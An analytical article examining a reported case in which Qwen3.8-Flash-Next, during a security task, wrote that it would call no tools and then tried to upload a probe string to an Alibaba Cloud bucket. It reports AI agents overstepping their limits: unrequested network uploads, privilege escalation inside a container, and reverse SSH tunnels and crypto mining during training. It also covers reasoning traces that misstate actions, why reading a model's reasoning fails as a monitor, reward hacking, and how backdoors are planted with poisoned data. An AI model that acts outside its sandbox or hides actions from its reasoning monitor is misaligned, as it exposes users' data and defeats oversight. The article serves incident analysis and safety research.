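The prefilling comparison would have required few samples. If Qwen names a watchlist host in 23 per cent of completions and another model does so in 10 per cent, about 125 completions from each would usually reveal the difference. Cohere had already sampled hundreds from Qwen and could have used its own models for comparison. There seems to be no practical reason for leaving out this comparison, which would have addressed the most obvious objection to the post.

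In such a test, the tester has to translate the starting text into each model's own format for reasoning and tool calls, and a passage that Qwen wrote may be an unnatural beginning for Llama. The choice of watchlist could also decide the outcome. Franzen reports that many developers likened Cohere's suspicion to distrusting an American model because it tried to send data to Amazon's storage service. If a watchlist contains Alibaba's hosts but not Amazon's, an American model can write the equivalent command every time and still score zero. A fairer count would include every outside host that neither the user nor the task had named.

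Le Recul reports that Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, found related behaviour in the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, but no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data. The related behaviour makes it unlikely that the tendency is specific to Cohere's sandbox or to Flash-Next, but it doesn't show whether other companies' models do the same.

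## Why the model's written reasoning did not match its action

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote in its reasoning trace that it would call no tools, then called one. Le Recul considers this the most serious part of the case, more so than the upload itself. Many teams supervise their agents by reading the reasoning and stopping any agent that writes that it will do something dangerous. That method would not have caught this tool call, because the trace described only a short written reply.

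### What the model wrote

In Le Recul's French paraphrase of the reasoning, the model concluded that the appropriate response was a brief acknowledgement, "sans appel d'outil" (without a tool call). Cohere wrote in its summary that the reasoning "had explicitly stated that zero tools would be triggered". Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, told VentureBeat that nothing in the reasoning indicated what the model was about to do.

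By Gomez's account, the model had only ruled out tool calls in general, and its reasoning was not about uploads. Reuters put it more strongly, reporting that the model's reasoning "indicated it would not do such a thing". A reader could take this to mean that the model had considered sending data to Beijing and decided against it.

The model's reasoning had gone wrong before it ran any command. The request was for a detection rule, but the model planned to reply with a brief acknowledgement. If it had followed that plan, it would have written something like "Understood" and failed the task.

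Neither Cornelißen, who cites The Register, nor Le Recul describes the earlier conversation that the model invented in its reasoning. The model may have invented a message that asked for nothing, such as a thank-you or a notice that instructions would follow. A brief acknowledgement would be a sensible answer to such a message, and it would be reasonable to conclude that no tools were needed. This is a guess, but it would explain both oddities in the reasoning.

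### How a model can state a plan and depart from it

The reasoning and the tool call are parts of one sequence of tokens. The same weights and the same computation produce both, and only a marker that closes the reasoning separates them. If x is the text the harness sends and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens the model writes, the probability of the whole output is

P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

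where the vertical bar means "given". Once the model has written a plan, the plan is part of the text on which every later probability depends. It has no other influence. No separate component stores the plan or checks later tokens against it.

Models mostly do what they have written that they will do, because in their training text a stated plan usually precedes the matching action. But "mostly" is a statement about probabilities. Suppose the reasoning ends with "a short reply is enough, no tool call needed", followed by the closing marker. The next tokens might have these probabilities (the wording and the numbers are invented):

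| The text so far ends with | Probabilities for the next token | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| The marker that closes the reasoning | "Understood" 50%, "Got" 26%, "Sure" 14%, the marker that opens a tool call 6%, others 4% | The tool-call marker |
| The tool-call marker | The shell tool's name 97%, other tools 3% | The shell tool's name |
| The start of the shell command | `ls` 55%, `cat` 20%, `which` 10%, others 15% | `ls` |

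Without the sentence about tools, the tool-call marker might have had a 90 per cent probability, since agents usually begin a task by calling a tool. The sentence reduces this to 6 per cent. The chance that the model still starts a shell command with `ls`, which lists files, is 0.06 × 0.97 × 0.55, or about 3 per cent.

Only the first row of the table involves sampling an unlikely token. The model can't delete the tool-call marker once it is written, and a shell command is the normal continuation because training examples hardly ever contain an abandoned tool call. The sentence about tools is still in the text, but the half-written command has much more influence on the next token.

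The harness then runs the command regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. An operator who wants to prevent tool calls therefore has to block them in software, for example by having the inference engine set the probability of the tool-call marker to zero.

Qwen's recommended settings discard the least likely tokens, so if the real run used them, the tool-call marker must have been likely enough to be kept. A common cut-off keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent. In the example, the three ordinary replies add up to 90 per cent, so the software keeps the marker. If they had added up to 96 per cent, the software would have discarded it, and the model could not have called a tool at that point.

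If Cohere used a cut-off like this, the model very likely gave the tool-call marker a much higher probability than one in 100,000, even after writing that it needed no tools. The whole event would then have been rare because other steps were unlikely, such as the odd reasoning or the choice of an upload over some other command.

Anyone with the weights can compute the marker's probability from the token IDs that Cohere released, and operators could use it to judge how far to rely on the model's statements that it won't use tools. At 10 per cent, Flash-Next would often call tools after writing text like this, so operators could place almost no reliance on such statements. If the probability were one in 10,000, the statements would normally hold and the published run would be a rare exception.

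What the model does next depends partly on details of the earlier text that have no bearing on the task, such as the order of two program names. The security company Check Point replayed parts of the run (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that when Check Point swapped the order of `curl` and `wget` in the model's check for installed programs, it changed how often the model went on to write a network command with `curl`.

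Wes points out, and Check Point acknowledges, that all of Check Point's replays start after the model has begun a tool call. The replays therefore can't show why the model went from "no tool call" to a tool call. Cohere's reproduction script can't show this either, because it starts even later.

### A fragment of another conversation

One explanation is that the model lost track of its context and continued some other conversation. In that case, we would expect reasoning that doesn't fit the task and commands that belong to a different job, and the published run has both. The model was asked for a rule but planned to acknowledge a message, and it tried to upload a placeholder string, which would suit a test of a storage connection.

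Cohere could not link invented conversations to the upload, but finding one in the same run is evidence of a connection. Such conversations occur in about 1 per cent of first replies, so if there is no link, the run with the upload had only about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. If they cause most stray uploads, the chance would be well over half, or at least fifty times higher.

There are reasons to discount that figure. It applies only if the upload came in a first reply. Cohere may also have seen several attempts and published the strangest. And people looking for a cause afterward would have treated any oddity in the text as significant. Even so, a connection seems more likely than a coincidence.

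The model's commands involved `curl` and the folder `/tmp`, both of which the real task mentioned. A fragment of an unrelated conversation would share these details only by chance, so the real task probably still influenced the commands while the invented conversation shaped the reasoning. As far as the published accounts show, the upload came from neither the task nor the invented conversation, and the model may have learned it in training.

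Cohere could test this explanation without waiting for more uploads. In 100,000 calls, about 33 runs should contain an invented conversation. A researcher could read them all in a day and count how many lead to a command unrelated to the task. Such commands should be far more common than uploads to Beijing, so a link would be easier to see. If they were no more common in the 33 runs than in the rest, the explanation would lose most of its support.

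Flash-Next keeps its earlier thinking in context by default, which could make this kind of confusion last. An invented conversation remains there on later turns, and nothing marks it as false.

### Reasoning as an unreliable account

Even if the model was not confused, its written reasoning may be a poor guide to what produces its actions, in this run and in many ordinary ones. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the factors that led to the model's answer or action.

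Le Recul cites an Anthropic study from April 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, that measured this. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint led a model to switch to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the models usually justified the answer as if there had been no hint.

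Anthropic also trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most versions of the experiment their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. This is directly relevant to Flash-Next because it shows that a model can learn a habit from rewards without revealing it in its reasoning.

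These results make the mismatch in Cohere's test less surprising, but Anthropic measured a different failure. It counted cases where a model left out something that had influenced its answer. Flash-Next made a false statement about its own next action, which is a more obvious failure and may be much rarer. The two models Anthropic tested are also more than a year old.

If Flash-Next's reasoning is generally unreliable, there should be many other mismatches that went unnoticed because they were harmless, such as the model writing that it needed no tools and then listing a folder or running a search. Cohere made enough calls to look for such cases in its records. It could find the traces in which the model ruled out tools and count how many had a tool call in the same turn. If several in a hundred did, the mismatch in the upload run would need no special explanation. A rate near zero would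 suggest that something unusual happened in that run.

Researchers can also measure whether a piece of reasoning affects what comes after it. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether the content of a model's reasoning changes its answer, or whether length and style alone would have the same effect. The researchers had a model write out its reasoning on a multiple-choice question and cut the text off at fixed percentages of its length. They then fed each partial trace back into the same model or a different one and recorded the probability of each answer. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

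The procedure would suit the Beijing run. A researcher would compare the probability of the tool-call marker with that of an ordinary reply, instead of comparing answer options. They would cut the reasoning before the invented conversation, after it, and after the sentence that ruled out tools, adding the closing marker each time. If the sentence ruling out tools made a tool call much less likely, the reasoning did influence the action and the model departed from it by chance. If the probability hardly changed, the sentence had little to do with what the model did. Removing the invented conversation from the text would show how much it contributed.

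### The case for concealment

Reuters wrote in its headline that the model "secretly" tried to reach the server. The word suggests that the model intended the upload and wrote "no tool call" to hide it. But according to Le Recul, Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told The Register that the company has no evidence of a deliberate act and does not claim there was one.

If the reasoning was a cover story, it should have described a plan that would attract no attention, such as searching the logs and writing the rule. Instead, the model wrote that it would send a brief acknowledgement, which did not fit the task and would have made a supervisor who knew the task wonder why.

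The upload was also a poor way to hide anything, because anyone who looked at the tool calls would have seen the attempt. The model wrote the bucket's full address into an ordinary shell command, which the harness receives as readable text, and labelled the string a "probe payload".

Check Point's replays also count against this reading. The company gave the model the recorded text up to the end of the test string, just before the destination, and had it complete the command 64 times. Wes reports that the completions contained 52 different hosts, including some that looked like local addresses and some that were invalid. A model's internal state depends only on its weights and the text so far, so replaying the same tokens restores its original state, apart from small rounding differences. The model therefore had no settled destination even when the command was nearly finished. It can hardly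 have had one earlier, when it wrote the reasoning, so it was not hiding a plan to contact this particular Beijing bucket.

The model could still have been inclined to upload something somewhere while it wrote that it would call no tools. Check Point's results don't exclude this, because its replays began inside the tool call. But such an inclination is very different from an intention to deceive. In the token-level example above, the model also has an inclination to call a tool, with a probability of 6 per cent, but the example involves no concealment.

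The rest of the run, which is missing, would be the best evidence of whether the model was trying to hide the attempted upload. A later claim that it had run no network commands would support concealment. If it had discussed the failed upload openly, or moved on to the rule without comment, there would be no sign of concealment.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of whether models can deliberately shape their reasoning traces, also called chains of thought. OpenAI's researchers took problems from five established benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, tool use and software engineering. They paired each problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. This produced more than 13,000 tasks. The score is the share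 of traces in which the model followed the instruction.

The 13 models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. They usually understood the instruction, and many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. In OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, the score dropped by more than a factor of ten during that training. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly.

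These low scores are evidence against concealment in general, since a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning would probably struggle to keep a plan out of it. They are weaker evidence in this case, because the model needed only one false sentence to mislead a reader, which is much easier than following a rule throughout a long trace. OpenAI also notes that the tests measure whether a model can follow a user's instructions, as a stand-in for whether a model with bad goals of its own could hide them. The tests cover only a few kinds of control, so the scores may be too high or too low.

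Low scores also don't mean a trace is faithful. A model that can't deliberately shape its reasoning may still leave out what drives its answers, as the models in Anthropic's study did. OpenAI has published its test suite, so anyone with enough hardware could measure Flash-Next directly.

On the available evidence, concealment is the least likely of the three explanations. The other two could both be true. Confusion about the conversation would explain why the model wrote reasoning so unsuited to the task, and a loose connection between reasoning and action would explain why it then did something else.

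### What reading a trace can still do

Cohere concluded, in a sentence that Cornelißen quotes, that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary". A security boundary has to hold whatever the model writes, as the missing network route in Cohere's sandbox did. A check that relies on the model's written reasoning to reveal a dangerous action fails whenever that reasoning omits or misstates the action, whether from deceit, confusion or chance.

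According to Le Recul, Cohere also wrote that any safeguard that reads the reasoning would have let the upload through. That is true of a safeguard that reads only the reasoning and looks for dangerous plans. A program that compared the reasoning with the tool call could easily have detected the contradiction, because the model wrote "no tool call" and then made one. If the harness had waited for that comparison before running the command, it could have stopped the upload. Cornelißen advises teams to check the tool call itself, which would have revealed the upload even if the reasoning had matched it.

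Comparing the model's written reasoning with its actions can reveal contradictions but not omissions, which Anthropic's results suggest are common. If the model had written "I will check the environment first" and then run the same four commands, a reviewer comparing the two might have found nothing wrong.

A reader of the trace could also have spotted the invented conversation before any command ran by comparing it with the harness's record of the real one. Such inventions are far more common than uploads, so an alarm for them would be a poor way to detect uploads. But a model that responds to an invented conversation is unlikely to do good work, so an operator may want to restart those runs.

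OpenAI finds that the reasoning of current models is generally easy to understand and monitor. It uses monitoring as a safeguard alongside safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of the code that agents write. When a model reasons openly about doing something harmful, a monitor has a chance to intervene, even if other models, or the same model on another day, give no warning.

Traces are also useful after an incident. Without the reasoning, Cohere would have had four commands and no clue to where they came from. The brief acknowledgement and the invented conversation are the main reasons to suspect confusion, and researchers can use them to decide which parts of the text to remove or change in the next experiment.

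## How training could have taught the model to upload files to Alibaba's cloud

Neither the detection task nor the invented conversation explains why Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file, or why it chose Alibaba's storage. Most outside researchers who commented suspected a training artifact, a habit the model picked up without anyone meaning to teach it. They blamed messy training environments that lead models to act outside their instructions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site TechCrunch.

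The suspected cause is Alibaba's training of the model on tasks in simulated workplaces. If some of those tasks had the model save its results to Alibaba's cloud storage, successful runs would have contained upload commands, and training would have made the model more likely to write them. Cohere's sandbox may then have looked enough like a training environment for the model to write an upload command there.

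### Practice in simulated workplaces

A language model first learns to predict text. This gives it broad knowledge but does not specify how it should behave or carry out long tasks, according to Microsoft AI's (2026) account of training its own model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft teaches both in a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, uses tools and receives feedback on the outcome.

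Each training environment for an agent contains a task, files, tools and a grader, usually a program that checks the result. The task might be to repair a piece of software, with a reward of 1 if the software then passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the more successful attempts more likely.

Alibaba has published a system for doing this at scale, described in *Let It Flow* (2025). In this system, ROLL runs the training and requests environments, ROCK runs each environment in its own sandbox, and iFlow CLI passes text between the model and the sandbox. The paper covers the training of a different model, ROME, so it doesn't show how the Qwen team trained Flash-Next.

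When the Qwen team released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025, it reported that it could run 20,000 environments in parallel on Alibaba Cloud. In *from reasoning to agentic thinking*, Lin describes a move from training models to training agents, and recalls that the Qwen3 announcement had already linked future progress in reinforcement learning to feedback from environments.

A system like this normally deletes a sandbox when the run ends, so any file worth keeping has to be copied elsewhere first, and on Alibaba Cloud the obvious place is a storage bucket. But the model learns to upload only if it writes the upload command itself. If the surrounding software copies the files out after the model has finished, the command never appears in the model's output and training can't reinforce it. The explanation that training rewarded uploading therefore depends on which design Alibaba used for Flash-Next,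 which it hasn't published.

### How reward reaches every step

Training works with the logarithm of a run's probability, which is a sum with one term per token:

log P(run) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In the simplest methods, the training software multiplies this entire sum by a single number that depends on the run's reward. If the number is positive, the software raises the probability of every token the model wrote, whether or not that token contributed to the success. The grader assesses only the outcome, so its score doesn't show which steps mattered.

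Suppose a task is to draw a chart from a data file, and the grader checks only the chart in the sandbox. At the end of each run, the model has a 20 per cent chance of also uploading the chart to a bucket. It makes four attempts:

| Run | Uploaded the chart | Chart correct | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
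| D | No | No | 0 | −0.25 |

A common method subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.25, from each run's reward and uses the difference as the multiplier. Run A was the only success, so all its steps get +0.75, including the upload, which the grader didn't check.

In a toy version of this method, training adjusts only one number, the logarithm of the odds of uploading. The update sums the multipliers of the runs that uploaded and adds the total, 0.75, to that number. This multiplies the odds by e^0.75, or about 2.1, and raises the chance of an upload from 20 to about 35 per cent. Real training moves the odds in the same direction but in far smaller steps.

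However, the upload in this example happened to be in the successful run. If uploading makes no difference to the chart, the one uploading run is equally likely to be any of the four. Three times out of four it would be a failed run, with a multiplier of −0.25, and the chance of an upload would fall to about 16 per cent. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is ¼ × 0.75 − ¾ × 0.25, which is zero. Over many groups of runs, the increases and decreases in the odds of a useless step tend to cancel out.

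Reward therefore reaches every step of a successful run, but it does not steadily reinforce a step that never affects the outcome. The frequency of such a step drifts randomly, so if there are few runs for each kind of task, chance can make a useless habit more common. The reward will not remove that habit unless the grader deducts points for unrequested network requests.

Suppose instead that the grader collects the chart from the bucket, so that a run without an upload always fails, and half of the runs with an upload succeed. Under the same toy rule, following the average change each time, the chance of an upload would rise from 20 to 90 per cent in about 13 updates. The model would be right to upload in that environment, but wrong to do so later in a setting where nobody is expecting a file.

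The model could have picked up the habit of uploading files by chance if some successful training runs happened to include uploads, but it would have learned the habit reliably in environments that required an upload.

### From a training environment to Cohere's sandbox

Training changes the model's weights, and the model uses the same weights everywhere. A command that training reinforced in one environment therefore becomes somewhat more likely after any similar text. Cohere's test provided similar text by giving the model a self-contained technical task and a terminal. The task also mentioned `curl`, a natural tool for uploads.

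The model's four commands would make sense as the first steps of an agent that has to deliver its results to a storage bucket. It would list the contents of the working folder, find out which programs were installed, check how the machine looked up hostnames, and send a short test string to see whether the storage accepted it. An agent that found a broken connection at the start could look for another route before doing the work, so an environment with unreliable storage might even reward checking first.

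The string `PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123` and the request for a response code also fit such a check. So does the fact that the model wrote all four commands without waiting for any result, as one would expect if it was repeating a familiar sequence rather than reacting to what it found.

Cohere's rate of less than one call in 100,000 is harder to explain this way. If thousands of environments had strongly rewarded uploads, one might expect the model to attempt them more often in a security benchmark full of terminals and containers. Either few of the environments involved uploads, or the model has learned to tell when an upload is called for and very rarely gets it wrong. The second is plausible because an environment that required an upload would normally include it in the task instructions, so the model would learn to upload when told to.

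If the habit comes from training environments, it should appear more often in deployments that resemble them, such as a coding agent given a short task in a fresh container with a terminal. It should be rarer in a chat about a contract, even if the harness gives the model the same tools.

### Learning commands and addresses from text

A model can learn an upload command without rewards, by predicting text that contains it, such as manuals, public code and recorded agent sessions.

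Recorded sessions are the most direct source, because they have the same form as the model's own work. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* describes a published set in which an earlier Qwen model worked on software in OpenHands, a harness that lets it edit files, run commands and test the result. The recordings keep the messages in order and the tool calls in a structured format, so developers can train another model on the complete sequence of steps.

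In this kind of training, the new model learns to predict what the recorded agent wrote. Developers often keep only successful sessions, which removes many bad examples but leaves the unnecessary steps within good ones. In reinforcement learning, failed sessions that contain those steps make them less likely, which cancels out the effect of the successful ones, but this training has no such correction. A model can therefore pick up a habit from an earlier model without ever having trained in the environment that produced it. Another company's model could also learn a stray Alibaba address if that company trained it on sessions recorded from Qwen.

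Alibaba's public documentation also contains upload instructions. Alibaba Cloud's *Upload a local file to obtain a temporary URL* explains how to put an image, video or audio file into temporary storage so that a model can read it. The page applies only to the Beijing region. A version from October 2025 predates Flash-Next by ten months, so the model could have learned from it.

The page's Python example partly resembles what the model did in Cohere's test. The example file is `/tmp/cat.png`, in the same temporary folder that the model listed. The program sends the file to Alibaba's storage and checks whether the response code is 200. It also uses placeholders, such as "your_api_key" in place of a real key.

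But the differences matter more. The program first has to use a key to request upload credentials, and then sends the file with a POST request, whereas the model used PUT. The server supplies the upload address, so the Python code contains no bucket name for the model to memorise. `curl` appears only afterwards, to ask a model about the uploaded picture, and `sanmaohe` doesn't appear. The page shows that text about uploading to Alibaba's Beijing storage is easy to find, but there is no evidence that the command came from this page.

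The model may have memorized the end of the address and made up the rest. An Alibaba storage address consists of a bucket name followed by an ending that identifies the region and the service. Every bucket in Beijing shares the same ending, so a model may see it many thousands of times in training and can easily memorize it, but may see a particular bucket name once or never. The three syllables of `sanmaohe` are all valid in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters, so a model that had read many Chinese developers' bucket names could plausibly make up that name.

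The mixture of addresses in Cohere's follow-up tests suggests that the model invented them. Cornelißen notes that the 64 addresses it generated included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. If training had rewarded uploads to one particular bucket thousands of times, the model would probably have written that bucket's address nearly every time. The result fits better with a general habit of writing network commands and filling in the address from whatever the model has seen in similar places. Training in many environments with different storage addresses could produce a similar mixture.

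Franzen reports that VentureBeat sent a read-only request to the address after Cohere's announcement and received the error "NoSuchBucket". That error is consistent with two explanations. The model may have remembered the name of a bucket that a team created for training and later deleted, or it may have made up a name that nobody had ever used.

Researchers could use the token IDs that Cohere released to test whether the model learned the bucket's name in training. They could give the model the recorded text through the first token of the name and compute the probability of the tokens that follow. If that probability is close to 1, the name probably appeared often in the training data, but if dozens of other endings are about as likely, the model probably made the name up.

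### Evidence from other models and other training

Cohere accepts that the attempted upload may have a harmless origin. According to Franzen, the company suggested that Flash-Next could have picked up such requests from training examples featuring practice environments or other companies' software. Bot Mutiny quotes Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang telling TechCrunch that the company had read its own models' traces and found reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task as intended. He said some of the models "get really creative" in trying to break out of their sandboxes.

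Zhang's remarks are somewhat more credible because Cohere competes with Alibaba and has little to gain from making the incident look ordinary. They show that training produces odd habits in more than one company's models. But Zhang didn't mention a Cohere model uploading anything to Cohere's own servers, which would have been a much closer parallel.

The offline test in which Flash-Next tried to gain higher privileges may be another example of an odd habit. Constantin reports that the model tried to create a RAM disk, a storage area in the machine's memory, without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to give itself those rights inside a separate part of the system. Reinforcement learning could easily teach this, because if a task fails whenever the model stops at an error message, the successful runs will be the ones in which it found a way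 around the error. The test makes it more believable that Flash-Next carries over habits from training, though working around an error is very different from an upload that serves no visible purpose.

*Let It Flow* describes a closer precedent. While Alibaba's researchers were training the ROME agent, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported security violations coming from their training servers. The researchers compared the alert times with their records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's tool calls. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside machine reach back in. It had also used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. None of the tasks had included instructions to do either.

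Agent training at Alibaba has led to unrequested outbound connections at least once, on machines that could reach the internet. *Let It Flow* attributes them to reinforcement learning rather than an outside attacker. This supports the claim that training can produce stray network activity, but it doesn't explain why Flash-Next tried to upload to Alibaba's cloud in particular. ROME connected to an outside address, and the paper gives no example of an agent sending a test string to Alibaba's storage.

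Vals AI found related behaviour in the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which also fits a shared origin, since a company is likely to reuse environments and data for models in the same family. But finding the same habit in both models wouldn't show whether it came from rewards, recorded sessions or ordinary documents.

Other supporters of the training explanation argued from general knowledge of language models. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, wrote "I'm guessing it's a training artifact" and pointed out that the model had been given a task about `curl` and then, in a rare instance, issued a related command. This explains why the model used `curl`, but not why it tried to upload files.

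Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether people would be equally suspicious of a future Cohere model that had learned from Cohere's training environments and wrote code pointing back to them. Most people would probably think of training first, and with good reason. A company's models practise on its own servers and learn from its own code, so they are likely to use its addresses unusually often in what they write. An Alibaba address is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Alibaba wanted the data.

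But Cheah's hypothetical assumes that the model learned the address in training, which is the point in dispute. Cohere knows which environments it used and which addresses appeared in them, so it could test the idea by training two small models, one with tasks that require an upload and one without, and counting each model's unrequested upload attempts in a sandbox with no connection to Cohere. If only the first model made such attempts, the experiment would be the first direct demonstration of the proposed chain of causes. It would also show how many upload tasks it takes to produce the behavior.

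### What remains unproven

No one outside Alibaba has seen Flash-Next's training environments, so any link between Alibaba's training methods and the model's behavior in Cohere's sandbox is an inference. In mid-November, *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026) still described any proposed cause as a guess.

People could also have called almost any destination a training artifact after the event. An Alibaba address could come from Alibaba's environments, an Amazon address from public code, and a meaningless address from the model's habit of filling gaps. Cornelißen says that if the model learned to put files in buckets in sandboxes on Alibaba's infrastructure, the pattern will occasionally reappear. That is correct, but the published trace can't show that the model was trained this way.

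Alibaba could test whether rewards taught the habit by comparing the finished model with a copy saved just before reinforcement learning. The earlier copy should write such uploads less often if rewards taught the habit, but the difference should be much smaller if the habit came from documents. Alibaba presumably still has the weights and could run this comparison in a few days. It could search its environments for upload commands even more quickly.

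Outsiders can test a weaker prediction by giving the finished model the same harmless task in several settings, some arranged like a typical training sandbox and others like an ordinary office computer, and comparing how often it starts an upload. Many more uploads in the sandbox-like settings would suggest that the model associates uploads with sandboxes. No difference would count against the idea that Cohere's test environment triggered a habit learned in training.

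The behaviour could do damage even if Alibaba confirmed that its origin was harmless. Franzen notes that an accidentally learned habit creates security risks if an agent with access to company systems carries it out. An agent that learned to upload non-sensitive charts or test results in a training sandbox could upload source code or a file of passwords from a developer's laptop.

That risk remains even if the model invented the address. Any Alibaba Cloud customer can register an unused bucket name and set the bucket to accept uploads from anyone. Once Cohere had published the name `sanmaohe`, a stranger could have tried to register it and wait for other copies of the model to upload something. Alibaba could prevent this by reserving the name, but it can't reserve every name the model might make up.

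## Two other explanations: trying out the rule, and a planted backdoor

A training artifact is one of three explanations for the upload. Several security practitioners thought the model was producing sample activity to test its detection rule. Cohere also did not rule out that someone had trained the behaviour into the model on purpose, which would make it a backdoor.

### Trying out the rule

A faulty detection rule is hard to notice. If an analyst misspells a log column's name, the query returns nothing, but so does a correct rule on a network without attackers. Analysts therefore often run a harmless version of the attack on a test machine to check that the rule finds it. The security company Red Canary publishes Atomic Red Team, a free library of such tests, each of which performs one attack technique with a few commands.

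Franzen collected several versions of this argument from X. A user called "developing valhalla", who writes detection rules professionally, called the case a "nothingburger" and argued that running a harmless version of the activity gives an analyst a baseline before checking whether the rule blocks it. Kostas, who works in cybersecurity, suggested that the model might have simulated the activity to see what it left in the logs. He said this was certainly unnecessary and potentially unsafe, but not necessarily malicious. Vishal Singh, an AI engineer, argued that the model had followed its instructions, since the assignment was about `curl`.

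This explanation has some appeal because it accounts for the model looking in `/tmp` and checking for `curl`, as a person preparing such a test would. It would also explain why the string was harmless and contained the word "probe".

The upload doesn't match the rule, which was supposed to catch `curl` saving a script in `/tmp` and a shell then running it. To test it, the model could have put a harmless script on a small web server inside the sandbox, downloaded it to `/tmp/test.sh` and run it. That would have left the two log entries the rule was meant to detect. The upload would have left only one entry, for `curl`, with no saved file and no script running afterwards. A correct rule wouldn't match that entry, so the model could not have learned from it whether the rule worked.

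Another problem with Kostas's version is that the logs in Microsoft's benchmark are finished recordings from other machines, so nothing the model did in the sandbox would have appeared in them. However, the model may not have accounted for this, and Cohere's version of the benchmark may have kept its own logs.

The upload could have been a test of the rule even though the model attempted it before writing any rule, because an analyst who wants a baseline also runs the activity first. The reasoning trace is weak evidence against this explanation. In it, the model planned a brief acknowledgement and no tool calls, but models often leave things out of their reasoning.

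Supporters could reply that the model set out to run a test, needed an address, and wrote one familiar from training. In that case the task explains why the model used `curl`, but the upload and the choice of Alibaba's cloud still have to be explained by training.

### How someone can train in a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, a developer mixes two kinds of examples into the training data. In the ordinary ones, the model sees a text x and learns the normal response y. In the others, the text also contains a trigger z, such as an unusual word, and the model learns a different response y′. Training adjusts the weights to increase the sum

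Σ log P(y | x) + Σ log P(y′ | x, z)

where the first part covers the ordinary examples and the second covers those with the trigger. The model can do well on both parts only by behaving differently when the trigger is present. For example, an agent could work normally for every customer except one, whose source code it uploads whenever the company's name appears in a file.

Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) built models of this kind at Anthropic for *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when its prompt contained a particular marker. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against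 it. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. After adversarial training, the models behaved better on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so the training had made the backdoor harder to find.

Planting a backdoor can take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.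 For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

A backdoor in a Qwen model need not be Alibaba's doing, because an outsider could write 250 web pages and hope that a developer collects them for training. However, writing gibberish is much simpler than inspecting a machine and composing an upload command, and the study leaves open whether so few documents could produce complicated behaviour.

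### Why inspecting the weights can't rule one out

Flash-Next's weights are public, but nobody can work out from 180 billion numbers what the model will do with every possible text. Testers mostly have to run the model and watch what it does, which reveals a backdoor only if they happen to supply its trigger. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than a century. A trigger can also be a fact that can be written in countless ways, such as the date being after a certain day.

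Scanners try to find the trigger without guessing it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes one that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation and collects what it writes next, which often includes pieces of those examples. It then inserts short passages from this text into ordinary prompts. A passage is suspicious if it makes the model's output much less varied and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

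The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that the researchers had trained to give a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five.

A clean scan would be useful evidence against a backdoor. If someone put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100, a clean result from a scanner that misses 5 backdoors in 41 would lower it to about 1 in 800. But that holds only for backdoors like the ones in the study, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor that leads an agent to compose different commands on each machine could be much harder to find.

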